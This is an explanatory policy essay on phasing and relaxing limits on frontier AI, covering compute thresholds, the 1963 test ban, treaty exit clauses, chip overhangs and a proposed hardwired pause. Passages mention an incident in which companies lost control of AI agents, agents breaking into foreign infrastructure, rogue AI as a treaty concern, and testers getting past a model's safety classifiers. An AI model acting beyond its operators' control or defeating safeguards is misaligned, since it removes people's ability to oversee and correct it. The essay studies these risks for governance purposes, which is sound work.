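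The law could define a threshold for the leading models by rank, such as the 15 models trained with the most computation, instead of by a fixed FLOP figure. The regulator would publish the matching figure each year, so companies would know it before they began training. The regulator would need honest reports of how much computation each model used, which is another reason to set up compute accounting early. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' self-reported figures.

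Quick revision also gives companies more chances to influence the result. Khan notes that an American agency cannot rewrite binding rules at will. It has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, which often takes a year or more. This procedure protects companies from sudden changes and the public from a regulator that has grown too close to the companies. An agency could take comments once on the method for calculating a threshold, then update the number without repeating the whole process. Companies would still lobby over the method, but they would have to do it in public and could not reopen the argument each time one of them was about to cross the threshold.

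## Whether working in phases delays the measures that matter

Even if a regulator can revise every rule, it may adopt the important one too late. Critics of phased programmes expect this delay because governments may spend the early phases on reports and audits while companies build the systems the later phases are meant to control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, adding that "it can't wait until 2027".

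A weak first phase causes delay only if a stronger measure was available at the start. If it wasn't, the weak phase may still be better than nothing. Whether phasing delays the measures that matter depends on how much AI changes during a phase and on what governments could have done instead.

### How far AI moves in eighteen months

The draft SAFE AI Act, which would put off most of its measures for 18 months, gives a realistic length for a preparatory phase. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic put the doubling time for the length of task that AI can complete at roughly four months. At that rate, 18 months contains 4.5 doublings, and task length grows by a factor of

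$$2^{18/4} = 2^{4.5} \approx 23.$$

If a model could complete a 16-hour task half the time at the start of the phase, its successors could complete a task of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks, equally often.

Some people think the four-month figure is too long, and others think it is too short. METR's January 2026 estimates gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, but about six and a half months for the whole series since 2019. Fist and colleagues use seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity.

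| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length | A 16-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 6.2 | 71-fold | about 1,140 hours |
| 4 months | 4.5 | 23-fold | about 360 hours |
| 5 months | 3.6 | 12-fold | about 190 hours |
| 7 months | 2.6 | 6-fold | about 95 hours |

Nobody can currently settle the matter by looking at the newest models, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. It's also unclear what a 23-fold increase means for safety, since a model that can work 23 times as long isn't 23 times as dangerous. But even the slowest rate in the table implies a sixfold increase, and whoever drafts the second phase would be writing rules for models that nobody had seen when the first began.

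The same arithmetic gives a maximum length for a phase. If a legislature is willing to accept a fourfold increase in task length before stronger rules apply, the phase can last eight months with a doubling time of four months, or fourteen with a doubling time of seven, so eighteen months is too long in either case.

This assumes that development continues at full speed during the phase. If a crude interim limit halved the pace, 18 months would contain 2.25 doublings instead of 4.5, and task length would grow about fivefold. The effect of a preparatory phase therefore depends heavily on whether it slows development. The SAFE bill includes only a partial means of doing so, the commerce secretary's power to halt a model.

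### The partial test ban and the thirty-three years after it

Nuclear testing is the best-known case of a first step that may have delayed the second. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for all testing to stop. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a comprehensive ban in 1958 and suspended their tests that autumn. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

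The talks repeatedly failed over underground tests. Other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground explosion looked much like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

That summer the three governments agreed to leave underground testing out of the ban. They signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, after less than two weeks of final negotiations. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and its preamble committed them to keep negotiating towards an end to all tests.

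After signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union moved their nuclear tests underground. The United States had carried out about 300 tests before the treaty and carried out about 700 more after it. The Soviet Union had carried out about 220 before the treaty, and its total eventually passed 700. A 1974 treaty limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, but it did not take effect until 1990. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. It is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

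On one reading, the partial ban reduced the pressure for a full one. Fallout frightened the public most. Parents had read about radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth, and once the tests were underground they had much less reason to protest. The treaty also strengthened the opponents of a full ban. To win the support of American military leaders, President Kennedy promised a vigorous underground testing programme and continued funding for the weapons laboratories. In 1978 the directors of the two main laboratories lobbied President Carter against a comprehensive ban, and his government scaled back its proposal.

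On the other reading, the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 was the most that anyone could get. In 1962 the United States and Britain offered a comprehensive treaty and a partial one, and the Soviet Union rejected both. The two sides still disagreed about inspections in 1963, and two-thirds of the US Senate would probably not have approved a full ban. Refusing the partial treaty would probably have caused more fallout without ending underground tests any sooner.

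The second reading seems right about 1963, and the first explains much of what happened later. The negotiators gave up little by taking the partial ban, but they failed to protect the next step. The preamble's promise had no deadline, and governments faced no penalty if they stopped negotiating. Meanwhile, the laboratories' budgets and staff depended on further tests.

A US law of 1992 handled this better by making a ban the default. Congress halted American nuclear tests for nine months, then allowed at most fifteen before the end of September 1996, and prohibited them after that unless another country tested. Supporters of testing would have needed a new law to continue, while the 1963 treaty had left it to supporters of a ban to win a new agreement. The Cold War had ended by 1992, which made restraint much easier, but the default still helped. President Clinton extended the halt, and the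 government never conducted any of the fifteen tests.

International proposals for AI also tend to begin with the easiest step. Amodei's first level of agreement with rival governments is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, which he considers the most feasible level, according to the AP report in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Such a ban would be well worth having, and neither side would give up much by signing it. But if it reassured the public while companies continued the more dangerous research out of sight, it would have roughly the same effect as the partial test ban.

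### Which mistake can be undone

A two-period example can show when waiting is sensible. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance ($p$) that the next generation of AI is dangerous, and that the regulator will learn whether it is after the first period. The regulator can limit AI now and relax the limit later, or wait and impose one later. A limit costs \$10 billion in the first period ($b$) and \$40 billion in the longer second period ($K$). If AI is dangerous and nobody limits it in time, the damage is \$1,000 billion ($D$).

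Either choice may be hard to reverse. Let $\ell$ be the probability that an unnecessary limit stays in place anyway, and $u$ the probability that a late limit fails because the technology has already spread or its owners are too strong. The expected cost of limiting now is

$$b + pK + (1-p)\,\ell K,$$

and the expected cost of waiting is

$$p\left[(1-u)K + uD\right].$$

With these figures, the best choice depends on which mistake is harder to undo.

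| Chance that an unneeded limit stays | Chance that a late limit fails | Expected cost of limiting now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | \$17.6 billion | \$13.6 billion |
| 10% | 50% | \$17.6 billion | \$52 billion |
| 50% | 10% | \$32 billion | \$13.6 billion |
| 50% | 50% | \$32 billion | \$52 billion |

The two middle rows have the same danger and costs but lead to opposite recommendations. In the last row, both mistakes are equally hard to undo, and limiting now is better because the damage from waiting is much larger. Even if an early limit were certain to be permanent, the regulator should still impose it as long as a late one had more than a 48 per cent chance of failing.

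The probability of danger still matters, because waiting becomes the better choice in the second row if that probability is below about 3 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can estimate such probabilities. Their objection is a little less damaging here because the regulator only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 3 per cent, though people whose estimates differ by orders of magnitude will disagree about that too.

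To add phasing to the example, suppose that the regulator spends \$2 billion in the first period on monitoring and trained auditors instead of imposing a limit. If this cuts the chance that a late limit fails from 50 to 20 per cent, the expected cost falls from \$52 billion with plain waiting to \$25.2 billion, which is still more than the \$17.6 billion cost of an easily relaxed limit. Preparation beats that limit only if it brings the chance of failure below about 12 per cent. It therefore has to make a later limit very likely to work, and producing reports that nobody can act on would not achieve this.

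### What economists disagree about

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the basic argument in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation. A government that leaves a wild area undeveloped can still build on it later, but cannot restore it after building. If the government expects to learn more about the area's value, it should require more than a positive expected return before building. Arrow and Fisher showed that this holds even for a government that is not averse to risk. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open "quasi-option value". In the example above, a limit that was certain to be permanent would have an expected cost of \$50 billion, compared with \$17.6 billion for one with a 10 per cent chance of becoming permanent, so the ability to relax the limit is worth \$32.4 billion.

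Arrow and Fisher's argument about irreversible choices can support either acting early on AI or waiting. Publishing a model's weights resembles building on the wild area in their example, which favours an early limit. But creating a regulator, or making companies spend billions on compliance, may be irreversible too. Robert Pindyck made this point about environmental policy in 2000, arguing that irreversible damage is a reason to act early and unrecoverable spending on the policy is a reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher's theorem doesn't settle which reason is stronger for AI.

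Recent models of AI regulation disagree mainly about how society learns. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology that raises productivity but may cause a disaster, and that some industries may be unable to abandon once they adopt it. In their model, people become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without bad news, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage grows with the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. This supports early restraint, especially where adoption is hard to reverse.

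Joshua Gans, however, concluded in a 2024 paper on learning about AI's harms that faster adoption can be better if regulators learn mainly by watching people use a technology. Faster adoption reveals problems sooner, and restricting use cuts off the evidence. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can withdraw the technology afterwards.

This can reverse the advice in the two-period example. Suppose the regulator has only an even chance of learning the truth while a limit is in place, and keeps the limit if it remains unsure. With a 10 per cent chance that an unneeded limit stays in place even after the regulator has learned the truth, the expected cost of limiting now rises from \$17.6 billion to \$33.8 billion. Waiting is then better unless a late limit has more than about a 31 per cent chance of failing.

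Gans's argument is most convincing for harms that appear in many small incidents, such as fraud or bad medical advice. It is less convincing for a single disaster, which leaves no chance to correct the policy. It also applies less to limits that stop companies from building stronger models but let everyone use the existing ones, as the AI Futures Project proposes. Regulators could keep learning from the existing models, though some dangers may appear only in stronger ones.

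In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever a developer privately learns about its technology. Their answer is simple: the developer works without a special tax up to a fixed quota and then has to stop. Without the quota, a developer might become slightly more optimistic at every step and never find a reason to stop. If the regulator also learns over time, it should adjust the quota as it learns.

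Of the three models, this one is closest to a phased capability limit. It supports setting a firm ceiling early and adjusting it in response to evidence, as the United States and China do in Plan A. It also supports building monitoring at the same time, because a regulator needs new information to adjust the quota sensibly.

All three models leave out much of what makes frontier AI difficult to govern. Acemoglu and Lensman, for example, study adoption, but the Hugging Face attack happened before that stage.

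### What governments adopted after the Hugging Face attack

The attack in July 2026 gave governments strong evidence that companies could lose control of AI agents. By early December, nearly five months later, governments had taken several steps.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Form |
|---|---|---|
| August | US government agrees a framework with AI companies for testing new models | Voluntary and unpublished |
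| Late September | United States and China agree on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue | Political agreement |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary |
| Autumn | California creates a process for validating AI auditors | State law |
| 9 November | Six governments and ten companies sign the Paris Call | Voluntary |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi agree that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI | Unwritten |
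| 3 December | Signatories of the accord accept dates for some of its controls | Voluntary |

None of these steps limits what a frontier company may build. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubled every four months, it more than doubled in the meantime.

California's new laws are the clearest example of preparation. Crowell & Moring describe them as creating a validation process for AI auditors. Illinois will require audits from 2028, the federal FRONTIER bill would need independent evaluators, and a compute cap would need people able to check a company's records. All three would benefit if California had already worked out who is qualified. California still pursued stronger laws, publishing recommendations for them in November.

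The White House Accord is harder to classify. It requires internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. CNA reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for the board committee to meet by then. A later law could build on these arrangements, much as Europe's rules for general-purpose models built on work that developers were already doing.

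But the administration has treated the accord as an alternative to a law. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, when the accord was announced, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". The accord's text, quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, says only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", and gives no date for doing so.

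Congress already had a binding alternative to the accord, the FRONTIER bill, which Representative Trahan introduced in July, the month of the attack. As Fist and colleagues describe it, the bill would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved, a rule that would have covered incidents like the July attack. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no technical standards for what auditors must test.

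Supporters of the accord could answer, as defenders of the partial test ban do, that nothing stronger was available. Trump might well have vetoed the bill, and Congress would soon face an election. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves important questions open. A company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it might also be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already punish such deception. The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

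This defence is plausible for the autumn of 2026, but the accord achieved less than the partial test ban did. The test ban was a binding treaty that ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, while the accord leaves the companies to decide most of what they have promised. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution similarly criticised the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had offered, saying they are "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the commitments are firm and public.

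Without a law, it would also be hard to turn the accord into a limit on development. Its signatories are supposed to meet regularly to set standards, but Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to pace AI. An antitrust waiver would remove that obstacle, but Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that it would let a small group of companies with shared commercial interests write the rules for everyone.

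The August testing framework prepared for legislation but also made it less useful. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met the largest companies at the White House to end confusion about the rules for frontier models, and that smaller companies were unhappy that the result stayed private. Government testers gained experience they would need under a law requiring approval before release, and companies got used to submitting their models. But the secrecy left legislators without much of the public evidence they would need to set a threshold.

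The response weakened existing measures in one respect. Trump's AI task force asked agencies for the year-long limit on companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents, even though it was also considering how to use liability law to hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing.

### The dialogue with China and the Paris Call

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to begin a dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel could be valuable if an AI agent from one country broke into infrastructure in the other, because the first government could explain that it had not ordered an attack. Much of its value depends on details that the governments have not published. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident"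 and who will answer at each end (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China announced greater cooperation on AI, but that there was no major breakthrough and the United States had tightened its chip restrictions only days earlier. After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. Neither government could easily check the other's compliance even with a written agreement, and without one they may disagree about what they promised.

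These talks probably did not displace anything stronger. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". For now, the two countries have a way to discuss accidents but no plan for a capability limit. Before the summit, Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would begin some of the work that a limit would require.

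The Paris Call is more explicitly preparatory. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic among its signatories. They promised to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. An international threshold would need something like this, because countries cannot enforce a common limit if they measure capabilities differently. The initial signatories did not include the United States, China, Google, Meta or xAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked teeth.

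It should be clearer in early 2027 whether the accord prepared for a law or replaced one. Trump's task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around 1 February, 120 days after he announced it, and a new Congress will be in session by then. Congress could use the method of the 1992 testing law and make the accord's four layers compulsory on a fixed date unless it votes for something else. As things stand, if Congress does nothing, the companies will continue under standards they wrote themselves.

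## How limits are relaxed or ended

Congress made an end to nuclear testing the default in 1992, and an agreement to limit AI also needs a default. The agreement may continue until the parties agree to end it, or end unless they agree to continue. A government deciding whether to join will want to know which, because it may later find that the danger was smaller than it feared, or that a country outside the agreement is catching up. It may not join if it can't leave. But if leaving is easy, every party has to prepare for another to leave, and those preparations weaken the limit.

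Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes relaxation conditions, which loosen a limit, from termination conditions, which end the whole agreement. Under a cap on training computation, the parties would relax the limit by raising the cap, and raising it far enough would amount to ending the agreement. Finke looked at treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and found none that stated conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover how a country can leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

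### How earlier treaties ended

In a 2001 article, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos explained why states often sign agreements for a limited term. When they are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains, they can try it for some years, see who benefits and then renegotiate. In her model, more uncertainty of this kind favours a shorter term. But renegotiating takes substantial resources, and if the parties can't tell whether a bad result came from the agreement or from something else, they learn less from the trial and may prefer a longer term.

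Her main example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but Italy, West Germany and others did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever under a treaty whose effects on their security and civilian nuclear industries they could not foresee. The compromise was a term of 25 years from 1970, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty for a fixed period or indefinitely. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote. By then most of them knew that its effects were acceptable to them. The countries without nuclear weapons also used the deadline to get promises in return, including a comprehensive test ban by 1996, but the indefinite extension left them no later deadline to use in the same way.

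Any party to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice, but not before 31 December 1936. Japan, which resented having a smaller battleship quota than Britain and the United States, gave notice in December 1934. The parties mostly kept to the battleship limits until the treaty ended, but they used the two years to prepare for its end. Japan was already designing the Yamato, which would be nearly twice the permitted size, and Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937.

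The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had no end date. Either country could leave on six months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. In December 2001 President Bush gave notice, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. The treaty ended the following June after thirty years, about twice as long as the Washington treaty's fixed term. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the NPT in 2003, and many members still don't accept that its withdrawal was valid.

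The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 had several end dates.

| Iran's obligation | Length |
|---|---|
| Enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges | 10 years |
| Enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg | 15 years |
| Let inspectors monitor the production of centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| Let inspectors monitor uranium mines and mills | 25 years |

This order is sensible because the monitoring would have continued for years after the limits ended. The expiry dates helped persuade Iran to sign, since it could expect other countries to eventually treat it like any other member of the NPT. They also gave the agreement's American opponents their best argument. President Obama conceded that Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb, would shrink almost to zero towards the end of the limits. President Trump called the expiry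 dates unacceptable when he withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, more than seven years before the first centrifuge limits were due to end. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year.

*AI breakout time* would apply the measure used in Iran's nuclear agreement to AI, setting the threshold for a pause by how long a skilled team would take to break out of it. The threshold could change as chips and methods improved. The parties would still have to decide what to do when the breakout time became too short, a problem for which Iran's agreement had no good solution.

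### Conditions for loosening an AI limit

Finke assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps training computation, with a few weaker countries outside it. He also assumes that no party can switch off another's chips, so each complies mainly to protect its reputation. He judges possible relaxation conditions by four criteria:

- accuracy, meaning that the limit loosens when the risk has actually fallen, even if companies try to meet the condition without making AI safer;
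- verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell whether the condition holds;
- sovereignty, meaning that a country that changes its mind has a plausible way out;
- precedent, meaning that similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
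| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties agree on later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

Finke thinks parties who fear AI as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s would care most about accuracy, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He doesn't calculate totals, but if the ratings are scored from 1 to 3 and the criteria are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points, followed by the absence of incidents with 21 and a fixed time limit with 19.

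Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to an agreement with no relaxation condition can still end it if they all consent. A single party may also be able to leave if circumstances have changed fundamentally and unforeseeably. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

A fixed time limit is easy to check but has little to do with safety. If companies expect the limit to lapse, they can prepare for a large training run while it is still in force, as the naval powers prepared to build battleships. Lobbyists also know from the expiry date when to press governments hardest.

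The absence of incidents looks like better evidence, but Finke's rating of "medium" for its accuracy seems generous. He says it is far from clear that a good record under the limit means development would be safe without it. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose. A rule that required zero incidents would probably never loosen the limit, because the database he cites counted 370 in 2025. The parties would have to agree on which incidents count and how many are tolerable.

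A global AI project would let its members devote more time to safety without losing a race to one another. But it would still need rules on when to proceed. If the agreement could end only once a particular country had joined the project, that country could keep the limit in force by staying out.

Finke uses "preparedness" to mean both safety research and society's ability to cope with stronger AI. An expert council could judge preparedness, but the members might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or be more willing to take risks. The council could instead require specific achievements, such as mathematical proof that a useful AI system meets its safety requirements, or a full explanation of a model's outputs using concepts that people understand. Many developers consider such proofs unattainable, so requiring them might make the limit permanent.

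Another possible condition is that paid testers fail to break a capable model's safeguards. In Finke's example, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system protected by Anthropic's classifiers, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the company opened a later challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Relaxing the limit on the basis of the first test would have been too early.

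### Five years or no fixed end

Finke recommends starting with a limit and agreeing later on how to loosen it, because nobody knows yet which achievements would be enough to justify loosening it. The ozone negotiators also worked in stages. In 1985 they signed a treaty that mainly committed them to research, and two years later in Montreal they added binding limits. Finke argues that AI changes too quickly for the limit to come second, so only the conditions for relaxing it should wait.

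His agreement would last five years, during which the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would have to accept them, which protects each country from conditions it considers too lax or too strict. If they couldn't agree within five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or end it. Any party could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice.

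Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave members bound while the outsider caught up. Four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author studied. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

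MIRI's draft agreement has no end date. A country that wants to withdraw must give twelve months' notice and surrender its AI chips when it leaves. Finke reports that Scher and colleagues would end the halt only once experts had reached a consensus on alignment methods, strong controls on misuse and proliferation were in place, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project existed.

The two proposals guard against different dangers. Finke worries that a country will refuse to join an agreement it cannot leave, or will cheat once it feels trapped. Scher and colleagues at MIRI worry that a member will leave and build superintelligence, making the other members' compliance irrelevant. They also plan to bring in or suppress any outsider that comes close to building it, because they expect a limit covering only the United States and China would otherwise fail within a couple of years. They therefore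 have less need for the quick exit Finke proposes.

A clause requiring a departing government to surrender its chips would make withdrawal much less attractive if it could be enforced. But a government that believes its survival is at stake is unlikely to hand over its most valuable computers, so the clause would be credible only if the other members could disable the chips or already had people beside them. The inspectors MIRI proposes would be there, though the departing government's soldiers could presumably remove them. The clause might also discourage China from signing, since China could not easily replace the chips it would be giving up.

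Finke's plan has the opposite weakness. A country that wants the limit to end can reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse an extension, all without withdrawing or breaking any rule. The NPT reduced this danger by letting a majority of its parties extend the treaty for everyone, and Finke suggests letting a designated subset of the parties approve the next phase. It would be safer if the limit stayed at its old level by default until the parties agreed on conditions, and a country that could not accept this could still withdraw. This default would make the agreement harder to join, but not nearly as hard as MIRI's.

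### Plan A and Plan S

The AI Futures Project's Plan A resumes training under joint supervision after a halt, while its Plan S keeps the halt longer. According to *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide to the scenario, the halt would also end in the project's preferred version of Plan S. The world would stop making frontier AI more capable, spend several years deciding how to proceed safely, and then resume. The two plans therefore differ mainly in how much the agreement must achieve before the world has learned to make stronger AI safe.

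The project thinks even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within about a decade, leading to another race. It says people should prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to be stable and think more capable AI would add little to safety research or be too dangerous, and Plan A if they expect the deal to be fragile and think stronger models would be both useful and safe to study.

Suppose that an agreement has the same probability $q$ of collapsing each year. The chance that it lasts $n$ years is

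$$(1-q)^n.$$

| Chance of collapse each year | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

An even chance of collapse within ten years implies an annual risk of almost 7 per cent. *Executive summary* cites the START treaties, which collapsed after about thirty years, as evidence that treaties don't last. But an AI agreement that lasted that long would allow a much longer halt than the project expects. The comparison may be too hopeful, because the parties would probably be more tempted to leave an AI agreement.

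Plan A needs a durable agreement too. If its deal had a 7 per cent risk of collapsing each year, it would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting from 2029 until superintelligence arrives in 2040. An early collapse would leave the world with more alignment research than under Plan S, some of it done with the help of stronger models, but those models would also be much closer to superintelligence. Plan A pauses again at about the level of the best human experts, and the project expects the step from there to superintelligence to take only two months without any restraint. If Plan S collapsed, developers would start again from the weaker models of 2029.

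Someone who thinks alignment needs twenty years of research, and that existing models can support that research, should work on making a halt last. A longer halt, even a stable one, would do little for someone who thinks research will stall without stronger models.

### What accumulates during a halt

A halt can also make its own collapse more dangerous. If chip production continues and researchers keep finding better methods, the world builds up an overhang, a reserve of unused chips and ideas that would allow a sudden advance once the halt ended. Suppose that the number of chips available for training doubles each year and that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After five years, developers could train a model equivalent to one that would have taken

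$$2^5 \times 3^5 = 32 \times 243 \approx 7{,}800$$

times as much computation as the largest run before the halt.

| During a five-year halt | Change in training chips | Gain from methods | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods both improve | 32-fold | 243-fold | 7,800-fold |
| Chips increase, methods stand still | 32-fold | None | 32-fold |
| No new training chips, methods improve | Falls to 44% | 243-fold | 108-fold |
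| No new training chips, methods stand still | Falls to 44% | None | Falls to 44% |

The last two rows assume that 15 per cent of the old chips leave service each year. The gain from methods is probably too high in the first and third rows, because a halt would slow research on methods too. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, though they would still want some to serve customers.

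A cap on each training run leaves a smaller overhang than a complete halt, because companies can use better methods in the runs they are still allowed. The reserve that builds up is mainly chips, so Finke's gradual relaxation would work well. If the parties doubled the cap every six months, companies would need two and a half years to use up a 32-fold reserve. This works only if the parties relax the limit on purpose, because the whole reserve becomes available at once if the agreement collapses.

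The growth in chips also makes cheating quicker. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that the longer everyone complies with a pause, the less time a secret project would need to reach the frozen frontier, even if the gap in ability stays the same. Suppose a project with a fixed share of the world's chips would take eight years to catch up if it began at the start of the pause. If the number of chips doubled annually, the same project would take one year if it began in the fourth year, and three months if it began at the end of the fifth. Plan A's pause from 2035 is meant to last five years, so inspectors would have to detect cheating much faster at its end than at its beginning.

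Plan A would build many new data centres during the agreement, partly to keep open projects far ahead of secret ones. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that if the agreement broke down with the data centres intact, they would allow a much faster race than the one the agreement had stopped. Plan A's remedy is for each country to destroy its chips before the other can capture them, but Davidson questions whether this would work.

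The doubt is reasonable, because agreements often break down slowly, through accusations and partial violations, and during such a dispute each government would have good reason to wait before destroying computers worth hundreds of billions of dollars. According to *Executive summary*, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building the data centres is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious threat and both verification and the mutual destruction of chips are reliable. These conditions are demanding, and if any of them looks doubtful when the agreement begins, the parties should delay construction until it improves.

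### The hardwired pause

A proposal from October 2026 would stop the reserve of chips from building up. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", and two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, described it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which would run existing models efficiently but restrict some operations that training requires. The pause would last about ten years and would need both the United States and China to take part.

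Some inference-only chips could have an approved model's weights built into their circuits. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because better models soon replace the ones they run. A pause would remove that problem. Governments would retire the old chips as the new ones arrived, and inspectors would check that nobody was using the remaining old chips for training. The world could keep using AI while its capacity to train new models shrank, as in the lower half of the table above.

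The supply chain makes this more practical than most limits. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, even a complete halt in AI chip production is feasible, and nobody could currently build a secret factory for the chips. Chips already in use are a bigger problem, because *The Closing Window* finds them considerably harder to track than new ones. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article on their proposal, that this matters less than it seems because a violation would have to be enormous. Training a model well beyond OpenAI's Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. In the English version in Mint, they concede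 that the pause might not last without a thorough count of existing chips.

Better training methods could make ten years too optimistic. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which presents the findings of *How to Catch a GPU*, estimates that a pause is enforceable while a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, and that active concealment could raise this figure. Fithian says Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If a project needs $N$ chips today and the number falls by a factor of $r$ each year, it will need 10,000 after

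$$\frac{\log(N/10{,}000)}{\log r}\ \text{years}.$$

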